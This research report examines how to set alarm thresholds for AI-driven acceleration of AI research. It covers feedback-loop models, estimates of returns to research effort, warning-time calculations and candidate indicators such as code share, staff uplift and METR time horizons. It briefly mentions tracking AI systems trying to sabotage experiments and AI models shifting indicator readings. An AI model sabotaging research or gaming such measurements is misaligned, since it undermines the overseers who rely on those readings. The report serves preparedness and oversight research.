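# Setting alarm thresholds for rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI research

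## Why an alarm is wanted and how it can go wrong

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better one, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". This was a thought experiment for decades, but it can now be partly measured, because AI systems do a large and growing share of the work inside the companies that build them. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that a year of progress at the AI company Anthropic now matches two years at the earlier pace. METR attributed most of the gain to AI assistance,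 with substantial uncertainty.

Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and informed people disagree about whether one is coming. If one did begin, there might be only months to react, which is too short for most legislatures and tight even for a company. Building an alarm means debating and deciding in advance what to measure, which reading (the threshold) should set it off, and ideally what happens next.

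### The feedback loop and what slows it

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do research act as additional researchers. The larger workforce then produces AI systems that are more capable researchers or need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them, and the workforce grows again. Earlier technologies had similar loops (better chips run better chip-design software), but here AI systems would do more of the work in each round themselves. The loop could also run through hardware, but new chips require factories and take years to produce, whereas improved software can be used almost at once. Most of the analysis therefore concerns an explosion driven by software alone.

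An AI research workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that frontier companies now employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write). In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a person's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes AI systems that are as skilled as human experts and cost the same to run as today's systems.

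Four frictions work against the loop. The best studied is diminishing returns. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and fields from computer hardware to drug development have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. Extra researchers also duplicate each other's work, or wait for results that can only come one after another.

Research also needs compute (computing hardware and time on it) and data. Someone has to test each new idea, and if convincing tests must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an explosion. Nobody knows whether tests must grow that way. Small experiments may mislead about what works at full scale, though researchers already extrapolate from very small ones with some success. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to fall short of what even the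 present pace of progress requires. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this shortage by practising on problems with checkable answers. In biology, checking an answer often requires slow laboratory work.

Tasks that AI systems cannot do can also limit the acceleration. If AI did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, the project would finish only ten times faster, however good the AI became at its part. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation can overcome this limit if it spreads fast enough, but they have no data on which research tasks will resist automation longest or how much those tasks will matter.

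Finally, some steps in AI research are slow. A large training run can take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that these waits might shrink with each cycle of AI improvement, because better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, though this is only a partial answer. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) finds that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time per cycle falls rapidly towards zero, and that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models imply. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever approaching infinity at a finite date. This neglected class matters at least as much for an alarm, since years of progress in a few months would be an emergency whatever happened afterwards.

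### Returns to research effort

In most of this literature, whether the loop outruns diminishing returns depends on the returns to research effort, r. This is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the research effort behind it doubles once. If doubling the effort doubles quality twice, r is 2. Once AI does all the research, better software is itself more research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more research effort than the next round needs, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the next needs, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate.

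Chan and colleagues model the growth of software quality A as $dA/dt = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$, where E is research labour, λ measures how strongly progress responds to additional labour, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. This rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β, which means that r = λ/β must be greater than 1.

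The most cited estimates come from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields, which would mean radical acceleration after full automation if nothing else limited progress. The 90% intervals are wide, and only the one for language models lies wholly above 1: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

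The data behind these estimates are weak, as Ho and Whitfill stress. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort, which leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, such as the design element that language models take from computer vision. For output, they had only an average rate of progress and had to assume it was constant. Compute is a larger problem, because labs' computing power grew along with their staff in the years the data cover, whereas in a software-driven explosion only the (automated) staff would grow. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of the research input. On a standard assumption about how labour and compute combine, holding compute fixed cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value, and all of them fall below 1. Whether r is above 1 therefore depends on how labour and compute are assumed to combine,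 which nobody has yet tested by experiment.

A newer estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is almost exactly at the threshold for an intelligence explosion. In the paper's model, an explosion requires both that AI systems become cheaper to run fast enough and that the range of research tasks they can do widens fast enough. The estimated returns are 1.07 for the first condition (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the second (0.60 to 8.22). Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli explicitly declines to call this a probability. The rate of efficiency progress would be useful for an alarm because companies could measure it now, and knowing its true value would by itself remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model.

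### How likely people think it is

Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, see "a coherent pathway" to an explosion and think it fits the existing evidence, but they do not say that an explosion is likely. They argue that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level an explosion needs, that newer systems are probably approaching it, and that the stakes justify urgent preparation while the question is open.

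In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates from the best current data that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. Naam also allows that the forecast could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

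Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that the usual evidence measures the right thing. Most tests of AI research ability use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI has improved quickly on those. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They also expect the pace of social transformation to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Even so, they take self-improvement seriously and want to test claims about it to get early warnings.

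*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Yet sixteen voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least eleven held both the worry and the doubt. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies. Interviewees suggested that company researchers have seen the progress at first hand, but also that believers are more likely to join such companies and that the companies have investors to impress. The sample was small and not random (the team invited 182 people), and the interviews predate the past year of progress, so the proportions deserve little weight.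 The mixture of worry and doubt is more informative. People who hold both have a use for an alarm, and Naam, who is more confident than most of them, also asks for better data.

### Four outcomes

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and the event it is meant to warn of either happens or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. A hospital alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs early treatment, illustrates all four.

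| | The patient develops sepsis | The patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| **The alarm sounds** | Hit: treatment starts early | False alarm: staff drop other work to examine a patient who is not in danger |
| **The alarm stays silent** | Miss: treatment starts late, perhaps too late | Correct rejection: nobody is disturbed |

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a real alarm of this type, a sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases and also swamped doctors with false alerts. Moving the threshold could not have fixed both problems, because a stricter setting would have missed even more patients and a looser one would have produced more false alerts.

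If an alarm misses an intelligence explosion, the acceleration will be under way before anyone has decided what to do about it. Chan and colleagues write that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close", because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish and some defences cannot speed up as much as the threats they counter. AI might accelerate the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to one person at a time. Oversight would also suffer, because the people best placed to notice a fault in the new systems would by then be doing less of the research.

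A false alarm also does harm. Slowing research in response delays any benefits it would have brought, including medical ones. Emergency powers also invite abuse, and Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows every company except its favourite. The loss of credibility may last longest. Doctors who receive too many false alerts start to ignore them, and governments would probably do the same. A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed one, since a paused project can restart, but this holds only for the first few false alarms.

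One of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed described the same dilemma: setting limits too early could hamper beneficial work, but "setting them too late means they're useless when you actually need them". Another raised a problem that arises before anyone chooses a threshold: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that prompted it. A test score is easy to check but may have little to do with an intelligence explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" is the real concern but is hard to check. Companies that have set their own thresholds already face this problem, and by late 2026 Anthropic's threshold was in dispute.

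### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Even a correct alarm can come too late to be useful. Economists classify indicators by when they change relative to an event such as a recession. Leading indicators change before it. Building permits, for example, tend to fall ahead of a recession because builders apply for fewer when they expect hard times. Coincident indicators, such as industrial production, change during the event. Lagging indicators, such as the average length of unemployment, change afterwards and serve mainly to confirm what happened.

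Indicators for AI can be sorted the same way, though the sorting rests on theory until an explosion actually occurs. The share of research tasks that AI systems complete without help should rise before progress speeds up, which would make it a leading indicator. The speed-up factor, meaning the current pace of AI progress divided by its pace in a stated baseline period, is coincident almost by definition. Effects on employment or economic growth would lag. Leading indicators give earlier warning but cause more false alarms, because what looks like the early stage of an event often comes to nothing. For example, builders cut back for many reasons besides a coming recession, and a company could automate most of its research tasks and then get stuck on the rest.

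Publication delays can move an indicator from one group to the next. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems for internal use. If outsiders can test a model only months after its developer starts using it, their coincident indicator is in practice a lagging one.

We have no record of alarms for an intelligence explosion, but we can learn how these choices turn out from recession forecasting. Economic forecasters have raised recession alarms in public for decades, and anyone can now check each alarm against what followed.

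## Defining the event and the warning time needed

Nobody can score an alarm as a hit or a false alarm without first deciding what counts as the event and when it began. For US recessions, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A decline has to meet each of the three criteria (depth, diffusion and duration) to some degree, but an extreme reading on one can make up for a weak reading on another. The slump of 2020 lasted only two months, but the committee called it a recession because it was so deep and widespread. The committee consults employment, income, industrial production and other monthly series, and gives them no fixed weights. It rejects the press's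 rule of thumb of two consecutive quarters of falling GDP, which the recession of 2001 did not meet.

This care takes time, because the committee waits for revised data and for any doubt to pass. Since its creation in 1978, it has announced the start of six recessions, each between 4 and 12 months late, with an average delay of 7.3 months. By NBER's count, recessions between 1945 and 2020 lasted 10.3 months on average. In 1991 and 2020 the announcement came after the recession was over, and in 2001 it came in the final month. But the committee has never had to change a date it announced. Its dates come too late to serve as an alarm but are very good for judging alarms afterwards. An intelligence explosion likewise calls for both a slow, careful definition and a separate, fast trigger.

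Rapid AI-driven acceleration of AI research has no precise definition yet. Chan and colleagues call writing one "tricky" and leave it to future work. Their wording, years of advances in months or less, covers both a speed-up factor of just over 2 (two years of progress in eleven months) and a factor of 30 (five years in two months). NBER's criteria for recessions carry over fairly well. Depth becomes the size of the speed-up, diffusion becomes the range of abilities (or companies) it reaches, and duration is how long it lasts.

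### Candidate definitions

| Definition | What someone must measure | Baseline period | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up factor of 2, 3 or 10 | The pace of AI progress, always by the same measure | Any, but the definition must state it | Only if the definition adds this |
| Threefold software progress, with an early warning at twofold | How fast the compute needed to train a model of given ability falls | 2020–23 | Plausibly, for the early warning |
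| Self-sustaining acceleration | How much better AI adds to research, and how much that research improves AI | None | Yes |
| Full automation of AI research | Whether the research could continue without people | None | Yes |

A bare speed-up factor is the simplest of these, but it depends heavily on the baseline. Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures were best fit by a separate trend for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering), roughly two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. An alarm set at a factor of 2, with a baseline from before reasoning models, might well have sounded when they arrived, even though people had devised the new methods. With a later baseline, it would not have sounded.

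Switching measures can create a false speed-up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. One estimate is a threefold improvement a year for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and another is tenfold a year for the whole process. Compared as exponential growth rates, the second is 2.1 times the first. An analyst who took the baseline from the first estimate and the current pace from the second would report that the pace had doubled when it had not changed.

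The definition should also address what causes the acceleration. In a pilot survey by METR (2025), eight experts in AI forecasting gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple its pace by 2029, and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records, gave 8%. But effective compute combines better algorithms with more hardware, so a company could raise it just by buying chips.

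Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, treats AI as dangerous once it could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. This would probably require automating more than three quarters of research tasks. The early warning is set at twice the 2020–23 pace, measured as three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly due to AI. A company that used to halve its training requirements every year would have to cut them to an eighth in 18 months. The long window makes it less likely that a lucky streak will trigger the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, luck is less of a concern, and one year's progress in six months is enough.

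Companies would use staff surveys and randomised trials to determine the cause, and would pause development while they investigated. A warning triggered by a twofold speedup would not help if the pace suddenly rose far beyond that, so the note adds a test of whether AI can carry out many research tasks alone.

Cunningham and colleagues define their event, *self-sustaining acceleration*, as a feedback loop strong enough for AI systems to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Two of the paper's authors and their colleagues avoided the older term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from slight feedback to fully autonomous growth (METR, 2026).

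Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The quantities are how strongly software progress responds to research effort, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to better software. Rough estimates are 1 for the first and 6.5 for the third, so the second must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

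Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so the gain averages about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think this is probably too high, because people overestimate their own gains and labour is only part of research. But 9% is an average, and the return per point has probably been rising. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the recent return would already have reached the threshold.

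Defining the event as self-sustaining acceleration has the advantage of needing no baseline, but the condition can hold while progress is still at an ordinary pace. It can also stop holding. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and rapid gains in one component do little once another becomes the bottleneck. Progress might also accelerate only on narrow tasks with checkable answers. A company could therefore meet the condition for a few months without an intelligence explosion following. Chan and colleagues treat the condition as necessary for a software-driven explosion, not as the explosion itself.

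"Full automation" of AI research is an ambiguous term. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. AI reaches "adequacy" when research could continue, though poorly, without people, "parity" when removing the AI would slow research more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for the automation of *most* research, which is met when a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, though it could have a few teams work without AI for a month. The larger problem is that automation does not guarantee acceleration, because the returns to research effort, r, may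 be below 1.

Economic definitions avoid most of these disputes. Under AI researcher Paul Christiano's test, a takeoff is fast if world output doubles within one year before it has completed a doubling over four years. Anyone could date such a takeoff from published statistics, but only long after an alarm would have been useful.

For scoring alarms, the best definition of the event seems to be a speed-up in software progress by a factor of 10 against a fixed baseline, lasting at least three months and due mainly to AI. That would fit two and a half years of progress into three months, far more than reasoning models or a change of measure could explain. If a longer duration can offset a smaller speed-up, as in NBER's approach to recessions, a factor of 5 that lasted a year could also qualify. Factors of 2 and 3 are more useful as thresholds for the alarm than as definitions of the event.

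### How much warning an alarm would give

The time between an alarm at 2 or 3 and a tenfold speed-up follows from Chan and colleagues' model of progress after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across three fields of AI, which gives a labour exponent λ of 1.40 and a difficulty exponent β of 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They also assume that the first doubling of software quality, A, takes 4.5 months. With these values, the pace of progress in their model rises tenfold in about 17 months.

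The same model gives the time to any other speed-up factor. Since λ − β is 0.39, the growth rate of A is proportional to $A^{0.39}$. Let k be the speed-up factor, with the pace at the moment of full automation as the baseline. Then $k = (A/A_0)^{0.39}$, and differentiating gives $dk/dt = k^2/T$ for some constant T. The solution is

$$\frac{1}{k} = 1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

The quantity 1/k is how many months it now takes to make one month's worth of progress at the baseline pace, and it falls in a straight line. The first doubling of A fixes T. It multiplies k by $2^{0.39} = 1.31$, which lowers 1/k from 1 to 0.763. That drop of 0.237 takes 4.5 months, so a drop from 1 to 0 would take 4.5/0.237, or 19 months. Hence

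$$t \approx 19\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)\ \text{months}$$

After full automation, the speed-up factor takes 9.5 months to reach 2, 12.7 to reach 3 and 17.1 to reach 10. An alarm set at 2 therefore goes off more than halfway through those 17.1 months and leaves 7.6 months before a tenfold speed-up, while an alarm set at 3 leaves 4.4.

These figures are very sensitive to r. In the next table, β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, while λ varies to produce each value of r. The other values above 1 come from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and their interval for language models.

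| r | Months to factor 2 | Months to factor 3 | Months to factor 10 | Warning from an alarm at 2 | Warning from an alarm at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.21 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 8.7 | 3.9 months | 2.2 months |
| 1.39 | 9.5 | 12.7 | 17.1 | 7.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 1.2 | 17 | 23 | 31 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 1.07 | 47 | 63 | 85 | 38 months | 22 months |
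| 1 or less | never | never | never | – | – |

If fixed compute cuts r to a third of its estimated value, or about 0.46, the pace halves in ten months. A large initial jump could still set off the alarm. Suppose full automation immediately quadrupled the pace by adding so many researchers. The speed-up factor would then fall back to 2 in two and a half months and to 1 in about seven. Alarms set at 2 and 3 would both go off, but the tenfold speed-up would never happen.

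The model also assumes that progress is still at its baseline pace when full automation arrives. This is doubtful, since METR's estimate for Anthropic already implies a factor of about 2 while people still do much of the research. The time between two factors depends less on this assumption. Going from 2 to 10 takes 7.6 months whatever the pace was at full automation, provided AI was already doing all the research when the factor passed 2. If the factor reaches 2 before full automation, the model can't be used to estimate the remaining warning time, which could be years.

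Other assumptions can lengthen or shorten the warning. If software quality improves threefold a year at the baseline pace, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and an alarm at 2 leaves almost 13 months of warning. At tenfold a year, it leaves about 6. Chan and colleagues apply the 4.5-month figure to a doubling during which progress is already accelerating. Applying it instead to the starting pace cuts the warning by an eighth in the central case and by half when r is 3.21. They also ignore limits on compute and data, and note that economists have checked such models only against growth of a few percent a year. Finally, r has to stay constant while software becomes about 370 times better, the improvement required for a tenfold speed-up in the central case.

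The smooth curve, which reaches infinity after 19 months, is also unrealistic because, as Ord stresses, AI improves in steps that each take time. Suppose the pace can change only once every three months, roughly the length of a large training run. With Chan and colleagues' exponents and a starting pace of one doubling per 4.5 months, the speed-up factor is 1.9 in month 9, 2.8 in month 12, 4.5 in month 15 and 10 in month 18. An alarm set at 3 would sound in month 15, only one model generation before the event. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that an explosion would be less sudden if it also depended on better chips, which would leave more warning time.

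Measuring progress over a long window can use up much of the warning time. Forethought's early warning requires three years of progress in 18 months, so its average includes earlier, slower progress. If the pace stays at the baseline until full automation and then follows the central curve, the warning comes in month 15.8. By then the current speed-up factor is almost 6, and a tenfold speed-up is 1.3 months away. The note recommends measuring every two months, so a company might not detect the warning until after the tenfold speed-up. The six-month version would sound in month 12.2, almost five months ahead of it. That version is more vulnerable to flukes, but the 18-month version is probably too slow to be useful when progress is accelerating this quickly.

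A single company could pause its own development within any of these intervals except perhaps the shortest. Most other responses take much longer. Clymer and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 20 participants, write that "most safety practices require over two years of preparation", and that securing AI software against the most capable attackers will take years of concerted effort. An alarm at 2 leaves two years only if r is between 1 and about 1.1. In the central case, even an alarm on the day of full automation leaves 17 months. Two years of preparation would therefore have to begin about seven months before full automation, based on evidence other than the acceleration that full automation is supposed to cause. If a committee had to confirm the alarm and took as long as NBER usually does to announce a recession, it would use up seven of the 17 months.

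## Choosing the indicators

If some safety measures take two years to prepare, work on them has to start before progress visibly accelerates. An alarm therefore needs leading indicators as well as a measure of the pace of progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. The data would come from experiments on AI systems, staff surveys, records of daily research work, and organisational facts such as headcount. Four metrics concern only human oversight, for example how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments. The other ten bear on AI research automation, the share of AI development work that AI systems do in place of people.

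### Six criteria

A useful indicator has a causal link to the event. Every research task that AI takes over adds to the research workforce, which is how the feedback loop would start. The share of automated tasks is therefore a better indicator than AI companies' stock prices, which also respond to interest rates. The indicator should change early enough to leave time for a response, and it should change little when nothing has happened. In the central case of the full-automation model, an alarm at a speed-up factor of 2 leaves 7.6 months of warning, so an indicator with a margin of error of a year of progress would be of little use. New readings have to arrive every month or two, and a given reading should mean the same next year as it does now. Neither a company nor an AI model should be able to shift the reading without changing the underlying reality.

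No candidate meets all six criteria. Company accounts are precise and hard to fake, but are only loosely connected to automation. A randomised trial gives the best evidence of cause and effect but takes months, and by then the AI systems in the trial are out of date.

The ratings in the table below are judgements, because there has been no intelligence explosion to test the indicators against. Three of the measures are not on Chan, Padarath and colleagues' list: the share of code written by AI, the share of research done with only high-level supervision, and the capabilities index.

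| Indicator | Timing | Causal link | Noise | Frequency | Comparability over time | Resistance to gaming | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time horizon | Leading | Medium | High for the best models | Each model release | Low when the tasks change | Medium | METR for public models, companies for internal ones |
| Trials of work with and without AI | Leading | Strong | High | Yearly at best | Low | Medium | METR, companies |
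| Research done with only high-level supervision | Leading | Strong | Medium | Monthly | Medium, if the definition stays fixed | Low | Companies |
| AI-written share of code | Leading | Weak | Low | Daily | Low near 100% | Low | Companies |
| Staff surveys | Leading | Medium | High | Monthly | Low | Low | Companies |
| Researchers' use of their time | Leading | Medium | Medium | Daily | Medium | Medium | Companies |
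| Compute used to run AI for research | Leading | Medium | Low | Daily | Medium | High | Companies |
| Compute's share of research spending | Leading, but perhaps late | Weak | Low | Quarterly | Medium | High | Companies |
| Capabilities index | Coincident | Strong for pace, none for cause | Medium | Each model release | Medium | Medium | Epoch AI for public models, companies for internal ones |
| Compute efficiency | Coincident | Strong for pace, weak for cause | High | Quarterly at best | Medium | Medium | Companies; outsiders can estimate it |
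| Number of researchers | Lagging | Weak | Medium | Quarterly | High | High | Companies; partly public |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues also suggest tracking which actions AI systems are allowed to take without human approval, and how much AI influences major decisions such as launching a training run. Both would be strong evidence of automation, but companies would first have to define which actions and decisions to count.

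### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026 the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved and added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

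Code figures overstate AI's effect for other reasons too. Writing code is only part of research, and the parts that people still do limit the overall gain. AI also does work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic did not gain four years of progress, because it would not have assigned an engineer to this work for four years. The share of code written by AI also has little room left to rise. An alarm set to sound when AI wrote half of all code would have sounded by May 2026 at the latest, while people still chose the problems and judged the results. A rise from 80% to 100% could accompany either a mild acceleration or an explosion.

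The share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision is better suited to an alarm. At Anthropic this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, so it can still rise by 74 percentage points. However, the definition is loose enough that a company could count a manager's quick look at the results as either high-level or close supervision. People also tend to delegate the easiest work first, so AI may do 26% of the work but much less of the work that limits progress.

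Extrapolations from such figures are uncertain, because many different curves would fit a few months of data equally well. For example, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

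In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably speed up less than its measures of research activity, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

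*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's newer figures, from November. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The "research intern" would have made a poor trigger for an alarm because its definition includes tasks of a few days but sets no success rate. Two months after the announcement, agents still failed at more than half of the tasks lasting a few hours.

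An average success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose researchers give agents equal numbers of training-run checks and inference coding tasks. At OpenAI's success rates, the agents complete 52% of them. If researchers learn what agents are good at and raise the share of checks to four fifths, the rate rises to 68%, although the AI has not improved. An alarm should use a fixed mix, or at least report each type of task separately.

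### What staff report and what trials find

Companies can also ask researchers about their staff uplift, meaning how many times faster they get their work done with AI than without it. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is the median answer from a poll of 130 people in March 2026, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. In later informal polls, held in October, some staff estimated gains of up to twelvefold, but METR gave these estimates little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long, as EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports.

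A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason to distrust self-reports. The participants were 16 experienced open-source developers working on large projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but they had actually taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

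METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives later data in which the slowdown has reversed and newer AI systems speed developers up materially. But METR now considers this type of trial unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. This removed the tasks with the largest gains, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. Many developers also now run several agents at once on different tasks, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

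So the trial works worst when AI helps most, which is when an alarm would depend on it. Surveys probably overestimate the gains, though Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that people may also underestimate them once they are used to AI and expect more of it. If both methods are used, the trial could provide a rough lower bound and the survey a rough upper bound. Even an exact figure for staff uplift would need converting into a figure for overall progress.

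### METR's task time horizon

Tests of AI systems avoid the problem of self-reports. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the most prominent measure based on such tests, METR's time horizon. It is how long a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes successfully half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task of length t is

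$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where h is the time horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The same curve gives the horizon for 80% success, which is a quarter of h if b is 1. The horizon is a measure of difficulty, so an agent with a horizon of two hours may finish a two-hour task in minutes. The human experts also came to each task without background knowledge, so the times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project.

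The horizon has grown quickly. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from The Information.

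METR has struggled to keep its tests hard enough to measure the best models. A benchmark saturates when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, every frontier model since 2024 has scored between 88% and 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and differences that small could be chance. METR's tasks had nearly saturated by February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is more than 14 months of progress, almost twice the warning that an alarm at a factor of 2 gives in the central case. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

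The remedy is longer tasks, which METR added to its tests in November, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper does not present them as a complete solution, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are expensive to build and to try out on people, so METR has fewer of them and more often has to estimate how long they take.

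New tasks also make the series less comparable over time. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some needed different software to attempt the tasks. An alarm that compares the present pace with a baseline from years ago requires testing old models on new tasks, so someone should preserve those models.

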